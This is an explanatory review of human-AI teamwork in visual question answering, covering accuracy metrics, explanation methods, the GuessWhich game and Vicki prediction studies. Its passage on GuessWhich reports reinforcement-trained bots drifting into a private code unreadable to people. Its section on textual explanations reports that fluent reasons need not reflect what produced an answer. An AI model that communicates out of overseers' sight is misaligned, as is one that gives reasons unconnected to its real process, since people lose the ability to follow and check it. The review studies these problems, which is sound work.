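# Human-AI teams in interactive visual question answering, and what machine explanations do for them

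## Why answering questions about images is teamwork

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image. Someone gives an AI system a photograph and asks how many bicycles are in it, or whether the pizza is vegetarian, and the system returns a word or a sentence. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task in this open form with two groups of users in mind, people with impaired sight and intelligence analysts. They also built the dataset on which much of the early work relied. Online workers wrote three questions for each of 204,721 photographs, under instructions to stump a "smart robot" with something any person could answer by looking, and ten other workers answered each question. A system's answer earns

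$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right)$$

where *n* is the number of those ten people who gave exactly the same answer, so that two matching people make two thirds of a point. People themselves score 83.30% on this scale. They reach 95.77% on yes/no questions, and part of the shortfall elsewhere probably comes from the exact matching, which treats "tan" and "off-white" as different answers.

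That score measures each answer separately, but people often ask more than one question. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving a photograph of yellow bananas. A system of the time correctly answered yes when asked whether the banana was ripe enough to eat, but answered green when then asked whether the bananas were mostly green or yellow. Anyone looking at the photograph would see the mistake immediately, but someone who couldn't see it would know only that the two answers conflict, since ripe bananas are not mostly green. They couldn't tell which answer was false and might reject the correct one.

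Contradictions like this were common. Selvaraju and colleagues paired questions that need some reasoning with simpler questions about what is visible. When systems got the reasoning question right, they got the simpler one wrong 28.14% of the time. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) tested a system on small sets of related questions that people had written, each set about a single fact in an image. The system answered 60.03% of the individual questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 26.13% of the sets. In one photograph it counted two people skiing and then, when the question changed, two people snowboarding. Far stronger systems have replaced these, but users can still catch errors by asking a second question.

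In such an exchange, the system has access to the image and supplies answers. The person has the goal (choosing whether to eat the banana), picks the questions and follow-ups, and decides what to believe. They form a human-AI team, a person and an AI system working on one task, and the natural measure of a team is its joint result. The person can worsen that result through over-reliance, which means accepting the system's answer when it is wrong, or under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. A team achieves complementary performance if it does better than both the person alone and the system alone. Someone who accepts every answer to a fixed set of questions cannot achieve this, because the team's score is then the same as the system's.

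### Who sees the image

How hard it is to decide what to believe depends mostly on who has the picture in view.

Agrawal and colleagues envisaged a system for people with impaired sight, in which only the system sees the image. The person can judge its answers only by common sense and whatever else the system tells them. To measure how far common sense goes, Agrawal and colleagues had workers answer questions without the image. The workers scored 40.81%, mostly from yes/no questions, where a guess is often right. On questions that ask for neither a yes or no nor a number, they scored 21.22%. A one-sentence caption raised the overall score to 57.47% on a smaller sample. These workers had no system's answers to check, but their scores suggest that plausibility is a weak test of an answer. For example, a person could reject "purple" as the color of a banana but could not tell whether "green"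 was wrong.

When both partners see the image, the person can usually check the AI's answer easily. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), who argued in *It Takes Two to Tango* that people need a theory of the AI's mind, had to design their study around this. If participants had seen the photograph, the question and the system's answer together, they could have marked the answer right or wrong at a glance, and the researchers would have learned nothing about how well they understood the system. The researchers therefore hid the answer and had participants predict it. Some answers are harder to check. Workers in the study by Agrawal and colleagues judged that 5.5% of a sample of questions needed an adult to answer them, including whether a wall shows a Flemish bricklaying pattern, and an adult who has never heard of Flemish bond can't tell by looking. Most people have the same problem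 with a radiograph. Counting a hundred small objects takes no expertise, but it takes long enough that a busy person may prefer to trust the machine.

A third arrangement gives the person a set of candidate images. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) built a game in which the system holds a secret photograph and the player asks questions to identify it from a pool of similar photographs on the screen. The player can compare each answer with the candidates but not with the secret photograph. Suppose the pool consists of kitchens and the system answers that the kettle is red. The player drops every kitchen without a red kettle. If the answer was wrong, the player has dropped the right kitchen, and nothing on the screen shows the mistake. The player discovers the error only if later answers rule out every remaining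 candidate, and even then has to work out which answer was wrong.

The people who most need a VQA system's answers thus tend to be the least able to check them, because they could not have answered the questions themselves. A sighted person looking at a banana, by contrast, can easily check what a system says about its colour but has little use for the answer. Designers of VQA systems have mostly tried to address this problem with explanations, but the explanations a system can offer depend on how it arrives at its answers, and that has changed a great deal since 2015.

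### From a fixed list of answers to free text

The early systems were classifiers that scored every answer on a fixed list and returned the one with the highest score. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers in their data, which covered 82.67% of all the answers people had given, and their best network scored 58.16%. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) analyses a later network that chose among 3,000 answers. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the winner of the 2017 VQA Challenge, which used the 3,129 correct answers that occurred more than eight times in the training data. For about 7% of its training questions, the list contained no correct answer. *Pythia v0.1* (2018) reports that thirty networks of this general design, with their outputs combined, reached 70.34% on the second version of the dataset.

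Models earned a good part of such scores without using the image. Agrawal and colleagues' best model for reading the question scored 50.39% without the picture, because so many questions have a usual answer, and 57.75% with it. More than a quarter of the number answers in the dataset, for example, are "2". The second version of the dataset pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so that blind guessing succeeds less often. The 1,000-answer classifier that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested had to pick something from its list even when asked about the shirt of a woman who was not in the photograph. Such failures were short and repetitive, so a user could hope to learn the habits behind them from a few dozen examples.

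Since about 2023, the usual VQA system has been a vision-language model (VLM), a large model that takes images and text as input and writes text. It generates its answer word by word rather than choosing from a list, so it can give a full sentence, point out that there is no woman in the picture, offer reasons and respond to follow-ups that refer to earlier parts of the conversation.

In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) compared nine such models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames showing complicated social situations, such as a boy yelping as a nurse gives him an injection. Twenty people described each image, fifty others voted for the best description, and the researchers measured how close in meaning every other description came to the winner. On the film frames, the four older models did worse than even the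 poorest human descriptions. The five newer ones, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the best human descriptions and almost never overlooked, misidentified or invented objects. This is strong evidence about ordinary scenes, but it comes from 200 images and tests descriptions rather than answers to questions. A model describing a scene can choose what to mention, while a person asking a question may pick exactly the detail the model gets wrong.

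In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on such details. They assembled 2,876 questions with short answers and kept a question only if three people, working independently, all solved it and nobody could work out the answer from the text alone. Then they removed the questions that current models already answered reliably. Of eight models, GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65.6%. It solved 89.9% of the questions on recognising shapes, 45.3% of those on reading text and 27.5% of those on counting, where no other model scored higher. Counting a question as solved if any one of three attempts is right raises the score, while selecting questions that are hard for models lowers it. The score is therefore not an estimate of the error rate in daily use, and neither is the near-absence of errors in the descriptions that Murlidaran and Eckstein collected. Together, the two studies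 suggest that models are dependable on the gist of a scene but much less so when the answer depends on an exact count, an exact spelling or the direction of a glance.

Examples from Su and colleagues show that repeating a question can expose some errors but not others. One image has a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models all read it as "grito", Spanish for a shout, on all three attempts. Another image has 106 rings of the same colour, which GPT-6 Astra counted as 56, 78 and 121. A user who cannot see the image would learn from repeating the question that the ring count is worthless. But repeating the question about the speech bubble would make "grito" look more certain, as would asking another company's model. These cases are hand-picked, and Su and colleagues do not claim to know how common either pattern is. The misreading also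 differs from the classifier's reflexive "2", because "grito" is the word one would expect in that bubble and a user relying on common sense would have no reason to doubt it.

### What a system can show besides its answer

In this field, an explanation is anything the system shows besides its answer to indicate why it gave that answer. Four kinds are common.

An attention map is a heat map over the image showing which regions weighed most in the answer. In many systems it falls out of the ordinary computation. The network of Teney and colleagues, for instance, represents the image as a set of *K* regions, in one version the 36 most prominent objects that a detector finds, and turns each region into a list of numbers *v<sub>i</sub>*. The question becomes another list of numbers, *q*. From these the network computes a relevance score for each region, converts the scores into weights that add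 up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the regions:

$$a_i = \mathbf{w}_a \cdot f_a([v_i, q]), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}, \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i v_i$$

Here *f<sub>a</sub>* is a layer of the network and **w**<sub>a</sub> is a list of numbers, both learned in training. Everything the network later uses from the image passes through the sum, so a region with a weight near zero hardly affects the answer. Overlaying the weights α<sub>i</sub> on the photograph gives the map.

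Other networks have no such weights to display. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, produces a heat map for them after the fact. The part of the network that processes the image contains many feature maps *A<sup>k</sup>*, grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern in different parts of the picture. Grad-CAM takes one possible answer *c*, with score *y<sup>c</sup>*, and calculates how much that score would change with a small change at each point of each grid. The average over the *Z* points of a grid becomes the weight of that grid. The method then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the places that speak for the answer. In formulas, following the account in *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification* (2023):

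$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k w_k^c A^k\right)$$

The calculation starts from a particular answer, so one photograph can have several maps. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, shows three maps for a photograph of a fire hydrant, one for each of the answers "red", "yellow" and "yellow and red".

Both kinds of map mark a place in the image without giving a reason, so the user has to work out why it mattered. As Selvaraju and colleagues point out, a highlighted banana does not tell anyone that its colour mattered and its size did not. It is also unclear what a good map should look like. Across 1,374 pairs of question and image, *Grad-CAM* reports a correlation of 0.136 between its maps and maps of where people looked to answer the same question, which is better than chance but very weak. The maps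 could be flawed, or they could equally be an accurate picture of a network that uses different parts of the image than people do. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, so a faithful map of a badly grounded answer should look odd.

A confidence display shows how strongly the system favours its answer. A classifier already produces the numbers for this display because it scores every answer on its list. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) drew the five highest scores as bars and left out the answers they belonged to. The meaning of a bar depends on the classifier's design. In many classifiers, the scores across the list add up to 1, so two good synonyms lower each other's scores. The network of Teney and colleagues gives each answer its own score between 0 and 1, so two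 synonyms can both score high. In either design, a bar at 0.8 doesn't guarantee that such answers are right eight times in ten. Agreement between stated confidence and actual success is called calibration, and someone has to test for it.

The last kind, the textual explanation, is a written reason for the answer. In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal states, from justifications, which only have to be consistent with its output. A program can assemble an introspective explanation from internal signals, for example by naming the objects with the highest attention weights. A justification may come from a network trained to imitate reasons people wrote. In one human-written example cited by Selvaraju and colleagues, the answer is that a person is snowboarding, and the reason is that they are on a snowboard. With a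 VLM, the user can ask for a reason, and the model writes it the same way it writes the answer.

The drawback of that convenience is that nothing in the procedure ties the stated reason to whatever produced the answer, and fluent prose reads equally well in support of a wrong answer. In the ring example, the written traces of the models that Su and colleagues examined go through the picture region by region, with coordinates, as a careful person would when counting, and arrive at totals between 16 and 171. Su and colleagues also reproduce a case from outside their benchmark in which a system reportedly answered a question about a table correctly but pointed to the wrong place in it. A user who checked that evidence would have had grounds to reject a correct answer.

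### What the studies measure

Researchers have tested whether any of this helps by measuring three different things, and they use words like "useful" for all three.

Some studies measure how well the team does at the shared task. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' game, this is the number of guesses the person needs to find the secret image after the conversation. For a blind user, it might be whether they picked up the right tin. This measure comes closest to what teams are for, but it combines the quality of the answers, the skill of the questions and the person's judgement, so we can't tell from a change in the result which of these caused it.

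Others measure correctness prediction, in which the user judges whether the system's answer is, or will be, right. This probes the user's mental model, meaning their working idea of what the system can do and where it fails. When the user can see the image, the experimenter has to ask for the prediction before revealing the answer, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did. When the user cannot see it, the experimenter can give the user the answer and ask whether to believe it, which is the decision a blind user faces.

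The remaining studies measure the user's opinion of the system, usually through ratings of trust, satisfaction or the quality of the explanation. Such ratings are easy to collect, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed in 2018 that researchers usually evaluated explanations by whether judges found them good or trusted the system more.

Users' trust, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the team's performance need not rise and fall together. If a system begins to attach a well-written reason to every answer, users may well trust its right and wrong answers more by the same amount. This would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Since users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed, whether the team does better depends on which mistake they used to make more often.

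Predicting the system better can also fail to help. Someone who knows that the system miscounts will predict its failures on counting questions quite well, but if they cannot see the image, they still do not know the count. The knowledge helps only if it leads them to act differently, such as by asking about colours instead or calling a neighbour. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left for future work the question of whether people who predict a system better also accomplish more with it.

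Users can even become more successful without understanding the system any better. In an image-guessing game, an explanation that mentions a window behind the kettle gives the player a second clue about the secret photograph. The player may find the photograph sooner without learning anything more about when to doubt the system. An experimenter who recorded only the number of guesses would wrongly conclude that the explanation had made the system easier to understand.

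## GuessWhich: measuring the person and the system together (2017)

Chattopadhyay and colleagues built GuessWhich, an image-guessing game, to score a person and a VQA system as one team. Their system, ALICE, had two versions. One had done better when paired with another machine, and they wanted to know whether it was also the better partner for people.

### How a game runs

ALICE receives a secret photograph. A captioning program writes a one-sentence description of it, which both ALICE and the player read, and the player picks the photograph in the pool that seems to fit best. In each of the nine rounds that follow, the player types a question, ALICE answers, and the player either keeps the same pick or switches. After the ninth round, the player clicks on one photograph after another, learning each time whether the click was right, until they find the secret one. The team's score is the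 secret photograph's rank, or its place in that sequence. If the player makes four wrong clicks before the right one, the rank is 5.

The game would be trivial if the secret photograph showed a kitchen and the others showed beaches, so the researchers picked distractors (the wrong photographs) that resembled the secret one. They used an image-recognition network to turn each photograph into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Photographs with similar content have points close together. For each of 80 kinds of object, the researchers averaged the points of all photographs containing that object and took the photograph nearest the average as a possible secret image. They drew three spheres of increasing size around it and sampled distractors from each in fixed proportions. They then looked through the 80 pools and kept ten of medium difficulty.

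The players were online workers, who earned $5 for a set of ten games, one per pool. They could earn up to $1 more for correct picks during the conversation and up to $2 for the final ranks. Most of the pay was fixed because a single wrong answer from ALICE, or a wrong caption, could make even a careful player do badly. Each worker could play only one set, since familiarity with ALICE might improve their results. About a quarter of those who started a set didn't finish it, and the researchers discarded their games.

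Two measures summarise the results of *N* games, where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rank in game *i*. They are the mean rank (MR) and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

A lower mean rank is better, as is a higher mean reciprocal rank. Suppose Ann plays four games and finds the photograph at ranks 1, 1, 4 and 14, while Ben's ranks are 3, 4, 4 and 5. Ann's mean rank is 20/4 = 5 and Ben's is 16/4 = 4, so Ben did better by that measure. But Ann's mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.07)/4 = 0.58, and Ben's is only (0.33 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20)/4 = 0.26. The mean rank counts every extra click equally, so Ann's one bad game is enough to raise her mean above Ben's. The mean reciprocal rank mostly rewards finding the photograph on the first click or two, and it hardly distinguishes a rank of 13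 from a rank of 14.

### Two ways to train ALICE

Both versions of ALICE come from Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They had trained two bots to play a similar game together. Q-BOT asked the questions, and A-BOT, called ALICE in GuessWhich, answered them.

The first version of A-BOT learned by imitating people. It was trained on conversations about 68,000 photographs, in which one person asked another ten questions about each photograph. A-BOT learned to give the human answer a high probability, given the photograph and the conversation so far. It often replied that it couldn't tell or didn't know. Das and colleagues suspected that it learned to give such safe answers because people answer the same question in many ways.

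The second version started from the first and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. Q-BOT saw the caption but not the photograph. After every answer it predicted the list of numbers that represents the secret photograph. If *y* is the true list and *ŷ<sub>t</sub>* is the prediction after round *t*, both bots received the reward

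$$r_t = \lVert y - \hat{y}_{t-1} \rVert^2 - \lVert y - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2$$

which is positive if the latest question and answer brought the prediction closer to the truth. This way nobody has to define a good question in advance. The researchers phased the reward in gradually. At first it governed only the tenth round, while the bots went on imitating people in the other nine, and with each further pass through the data one more round switched over. An abrupt change could have let one odd question derail the rest of a conversation.

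Tuning improved the bots' performance when they played with each other. The test used about 9,500 photographs that had not been used in tuning, which were ranked by their distance from Q-BOT's prediction. After ten rounds, the tuned pair ranked the secret photograph more than 3 percentile points higher than the imitating pair did, or nearly 300 places. The tuned bots got stuck repeating themselves less often, and A-BOT's answers became more informative. Where it would once have answered that it couldn't see, it might now answer "It is hard to tell but I think it's black".

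### The result with people

Chattopadhyay and colleagues collected 28 complete sets of ten games for each version of ALICE, 560 games in all. They also had the bots play on their own. The table gives the mean ranks, with 95% intervals for the human teams.

| Who asks the questions | Imitating ALICE | Tuned ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.86 ± 0.53 | 7.19 ± 0.55 |
| Imitating Q-BOT | 5.6 | 5.3 |
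| Tuned Q-BOT | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People needed slightly more clicks with the tuned ALICE. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.27 ± 0.03 for the imitating version and 0.25 ± 0.03 for the tuned one. Neither difference is statistically significant, and a test that compares the ranks directly gave *p* = 0.44, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap this large. Players also rated the two versions about equally on all six qualities they were asked about, including accuracy, consistency and fluency.

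The final clicks give only one rank per game. To follow players through the rounds, the researchers took the photograph a player had picked after each answer, sorted the pool by similarity to it and recorded the secret photograph's rank. This is a rough estimate, since a player may have picked a photograph for a detail that the network does not capture. The two versions also performed about equally on this measure throughout, and both did clearly better than random picks.

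In the final ranking, however, the human teams did only about 25% better than a program clicking at random, which implies that the program needed roughly nine clicks. A caption and nine questions therefore saved people about two clicks. That leaves little room for one version of ALICE to do better than the other. The final rank also can't separate what players learned from ALICE from what they already knew from the caption.

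### Why the gain did not carry over

Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that progress between bots does not seem to predict progress with people. Their own table suggests a narrower reading, because nearly all of the benefit of tuning came from Q-BOT, which asks the questions and makes the final guess. Replacing the imitating Q-BOT with the tuned one improves the mean rank by 0.9 with the first ALICE and by 0.6 with the second, while replacing ALICE improves it by 0.3 at most. In GuessWhich, a person does both of Q-BOT's jobs, so people were playing with ALICE, which tuning had barely improved.

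The sample was also too small to reveal an improvement of that size. If the two groups of games are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 clicks in favour of the tuned version to 1.1 clicks against it. People may therefore have gained the same 0.3 clicks as the imitating Q-BOT did, but they are unlikely to have gained 0.9, the advantage of the fully tuned pair over the imitating pair. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 560 games came from 56 people playing the same ten pools, and one person's games tend to resemble each other. But the two averages moved closer together as the researchers collected more data, so a large true difference is unlikely.

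Another possible explanation is that the bots had developed a private code. The reward depends on Q-BOT's prediction and doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meaning. Das and colleagues showed how this can happen in a toy world of 64 images that differed only in shape, colour and style. The bots started with meaningless symbols and settled on a system in which, for example, Q-BOT sent X to ask about colour and A-BOT sent 1 for purple. When A-BOT had at least 64 symbols to choose from, it ignored the questions and sent one symbol that identified the whole image.

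Bots that start with English can also drift away from it. *GuessWhat?!* (2016) introduced a related game in which both players see a photograph and one asks questions to find out which object in it the other has in mind. The answers are limited to yes, no or not applicable. According to *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017), people played it more than 150,000 times to supply training data. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) reports that bots came close to human success at this kind of task, but their language drifted towards the contrived. *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) describes the same trade-off and notes that the drift sometimes ends in unintelligible code. One remedy is to give each bot several partners, since a code shared with only one of them is useless with the rest. Agarwal, Gurumurthy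 and colleagues tried this in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (2018). Human judges found the resulting conversations more relevant and coherent, and task performance did not fall.

There is direct evidence, though, that ALICE does not use a private code. Das and colleagues gave people transcripts of the bots' conversations along with 16 photographs and asked which one the bots were discussing. The right photograph had a mean rank of 3.70 after conversations between the imitating bots and 2.73 after conversations between the tuned ones, so people could evidently follow the tuned bots' English, and it helped them more. These readers saw Q-BOT's questions, whereas GuessWhich players had to think of their own, so the two results are compatible if tuning mainly improved the questions. Das and colleagues also observed that the tuned Q-BOT had shifted towards questions that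 A-BOT was good at answering. A new player doesn't know which questions ALICE answers well. The players mostly asked yes/no questions, followed by questions about colour and number, and some just typed a word such as "people".

People did worse than even the imitating Q-BOT, but the way the researchers built the pools may have helped the bots. The secret photograph lay at the centre of its distractors and close to the average for its kind of object. Q-BOT guesses by predicting a point in a space similar to the one used to build the pools, so even a vague prediction near the middle would tend to land close to the right photograph, an advantage that a person choosing by eye doesn't have. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test this, so their comparison between people and bots is weaker evidence than their comparison between the two versions of ALICE.

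ALICE gave answers without explanations, but the same study design can be used to test explanations, and a version of the game with them followed in 2019. An experimenter can keep the pools, the number of questions and the pay the same, switch the explanations on for half of the players and count clicks. Based on these results, narrowing the interval for the difference to plus or minus 0.3 clicks would take roughly 1,800 games per version instead of 280. An experimenter should also record the questions, because the questioner mattered much more than ALICE in the games between bots, and an explanation might help players just by showing them what to ask.

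### Games with vision-language models

ALICE was a weak system, so the gap might have closed as models improved. Most of the recent evidence comes from reference games, in which a director describes one item from a set and a matcher tries to pick it out. The pair goes through the same items several times. Human pairs typically get faster and more accurate as they settle on short names for the items.

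In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 play a game with ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. The partners took turns as director. Pairs of people rose from 81% correct in the first block of ten turns to 93% in the fifth. Pairs of GPT-5 copies rose from 56% to 99%, while mixed pairs started at 54% and only reached about 70%. The copies' score would have been a very poor predictor of how well GPT-5 does with a person.

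Part of the trouble was that people mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while the copies of GPT-5 sent each other geometric descriptions of nearly 60 words. Jones and colleagues therefore wrote a new prompt that asked for short analogies, and refined it in games between copies until the descriptions looked human. The copies again did very well together. With human partners, the new prompt raised accuracy a little over the old one (*p* = 0.04), but the mixed pairs remained far behind pairs of people. This is the same problem as in GuessWhich, now with a much stronger model and a sample large enough to show a clear gap. Jones and colleagues suggest that two copies interpret an ambiguous figure the same way from the start, while a person and a model do not.

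Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let partners chat freely while they put pictures of 12 baskets in order over four rounds. Two copies of GPT-5.2 placed 92% of the baskets correctly in the first round, against about 80% for two people. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lowest of all the pairings and did not improve. The two mixed conditions had only 17 and 22 pairs, but the differences are large. Some causes were mundane, such as GPT-5.2 describing the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds.

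Unlike the copies of GPT-5 with the tangrams, the copies of GPT-5.2 got worse with practice, ending at 77%. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 on the baskets again. Accuracy was high throughout, but the models shortened their descriptions sharply only when the prompt explicitly told them to. The models could also look back at the images from earlier rounds, which they could not do in the first basket study, so the earlier decline may have had more to do with memory than with teamwork. If scores between copies depend this much on the set-up, they are an unreliable basis for predictions about people.

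A model may also interpret its own descriptions more accurately than people do. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people used a GPT model's descriptions to choose among ten invented flags. They did about as well as the average of four models, but the GPT model outperformed them in all three conditions.

Researchers still train models on conversations between models. In *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement* (2025), Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash play both sides of a guessing game much like GuessWhich, with four photographs and up to three questions. They then trained the model on the conversations that ended in a correct guess. In one version of the experiment, success in the game rose from 18.4% to 23.6%, and accuracy on ordinary yes/no questions about images rose from 73.0%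 to 83.4%. The second gain suggests that the model did not just learn a private code, which would not help it answer questions written by people. But no people played the game, so it is still unknown whether the trained model is a better partner for them.

In one case, training between models clearly carried over to people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker model produce four descriptions of an image and a listener model guess from each. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that the listener had understood. In games with people, using sets of four photographs, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game while the listeners' success rose by 16%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained for success alone, whose messages were longer. The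 trends were similar when GPT-5-mini replaced the human listeners, so the model was a fair substitute for people here.

The listener may explain the difference from the 2017 bots. Das and colleagues trained both bots at once, so either could adjust to the other's habits. Vaduguru and colleagues first trained their listener on descriptions written by people, then left it unchanged while the speaker learned, so the speaker could succeed only with words the listener had learned from people. They also paired people with the speaker, the side that training had improved. In GuessWhich, training had improved Q-BOT, but a person took its place.

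## Predicting what the system will answer (2017 and 2018)

GuessWhich players had to choose their questions without knowing what ALICE was good at, and their scores did not show whether they ever found out. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, including Chattopadhyay, measured this knowledge directly in a 2017 paper. The paper starts from theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and knowledge to others and to recognise that these may differ from one's own. Studies had found that the most effective human teams tend to have members who are good at this. AI researchers had applied the idea by building systems that predict what people intend, believe or will do next. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued that people also need a "theory of AI's mind", a sense of the system's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

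This does not require anyone to learn how a neural network works. Users only need to know how the system tends to behave, as a cook knows that an oven runs hot on the left. The argument does depend on people lacking this knowledge at first. People tend to expect a new machine to behave like a person, but networks fail in ways that people do not. For example, a person who can name the colour of the grass can also notice that there is no grass, so a user may assume that a system can too. If people reason this way, they will misjudge a system until they have watched it work, and an experimenter can test whether they do.

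### Vicki and its habits

Both papers use a network that Jiasen Lu and colleagues published in 2016 and that Chandrasekaran and colleagues called Vicki. It learned from 248,349 pairs of questions and images, and it picks one of 1,000 possible answers. It scored 62.2% on the standard test. Vicki computes attention weights for the words of the question and the regions of the image, which gave the researchers internal signals to show people.

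Vicki always gives the same answer to the same question about the same image, and its mistakes follow patterns. When asked the colour of a small object, such as a soda can, it may name the dominant colour of the whole picture. When asked the colour of the grass in a series of pictures without any grass, it answered "blue". It answered "banana" when asked what the sign said in pictures where a banana was the most prominent object, and "pizza" when asked what kind of animal a pizza was. In other cases the picture hardly affects the answer. A question about the colour of a banana often gets "yellow" whatever the banana looks like, and "Is it raining?" usually gets "no". According to an analysis the paper cites, 49% of the time Vicki reaches its final answer after half of the question.

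A user could discover each of these habits by watching the system, but few would guess them in advance, because no person who understood the question would call a pizza an animal.

### Two tests

In failure prediction, a worker sees an image and a question and guesses whether Vicki will answer correctly. An answer counts as correct if at least three of the ten people who answered the question for the dataset also gave it. In knowledge prediction, the worker picks the exact answer they expect from Vicki from a drop-down list of all 1,000 possible answers. This is harder, because someone who knows that Vicki is bad at counting can predict that it will miscount a crowd, but has to know more to predict that it will answer "4".

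Neither test shows the worker Vicki's answer beforehand, because it would be too easy to check against the image. This makes the task odd, since workers predict answers they don't need. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had other situations in mind, such as a user who cannot name a bird's species, has hours of surveillance video to get through, or is blind. They expected that people who could predict Vicki's answer from the image would also be good at working out from Vicki's answer what the image actually contains. A blind user needs that second skill, but the researchers left it for later work.

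The tests also use different images. For failure prediction, the researchers used only images that someone had asked the question about. For knowledge prediction, they also paired questions with random images, because Vicki outputs an answer even when no answer would be correct, such as a colour for an umbrella that isn't in the image.

### What untrained people expected

In the 2017 paper, the researchers first measured what people expected of the system before seeing it work. They told workers only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images. In failure prediction, 88 workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly for 1,000 question-image pairs, and they were right 59.88% of the time. Always guessing that Vicki would succeed would have been right for 61.52% of the pairs.

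They were too optimistic, predicting success 75.46% of the time, and they often expected Vicki to get counting questions right, at which VQA systems of the time were poor. The paper also gives a corrected accuracy of 54.24%, which gives equal weight to Vicki's successes and its failures, so that always guessing success would score 50%. From these figures it is possible to work out how many of Vicki's errors people saw coming. Let *h* be the share of Vicki's correct answers that people expected to be correct, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that they expected to be wrong. Then

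$$0.6152\,h + 0.3848\,f = 0.5988, \qquad \frac{h+f}{2} = 0.5424$$

which gives *h* ≈ 0.79 and *f* ≈ 0.30. Untrained people foresaw fewer than a third of the errors. If they had relied on Vicki whenever they expected it to succeed, they would have accepted about 70% of its wrong answers.

In knowledge prediction, 173 workers guessed Vicki's exact answer 24.81% of the time, only slightly better than the 15.79% they would have scored by always guessing "yes", its most frequent answer.

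In a survey of 321 people, 80–90% thought that AI could already recognise faces and infer someone's mood from their social media posts, and 65–70% thought that it could drive a car. They were more divided on whether it could describe an image in a sentence, although the captioning program in GuessWhich did this in the same year. The survey suggests that people's expectations came from what they had picked up about AI from the news, which gave them little idea of which visual tasks were hard for it.

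### Learning from fifty examples

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then tested whether people could learn how Vicki tends to answer. They chose seven common questions from the dataset, about the animal in the picture, the time, people's activities, rain, the type of room, the number of people and the colour of the umbrella.

Each worker got one of these questions and 100 images, the first 50 for practice and the other 50 for the test. After each practice guess, workers who received feedback saw a running score and whether Vicki had answered correctly or, in knowledge prediction, what it had answered. The others went through the same number of images without feedback. Nobody got feedback during the test.

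The 2018 paper reports 28,000 responses from 280 workers, who earned $3 on average plus a bonus of $0.44 for good predictions. As in GuessWhich, nobody could take part twice. The table gives the average scores on the 50 test images.

| | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 58.29% (always "correct") | 31.43% (Vicki's commonest answer to each question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
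| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback added about 13 percentage points in failure prediction and 30 in knowledge prediction. Part of the gain in knowledge prediction came from learning patterns that don't depend on the image, such as Vicki answering "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of clock times. Someone who learned only the most common answer to their question ("dog", "daytime", "standing", "no", "kitchen", "1" or "black") and gave it 50 times would have scored 31.43% on average. The workers scored almost 20 points higher, so they must also have learned how Vicki's answer changes with the image.

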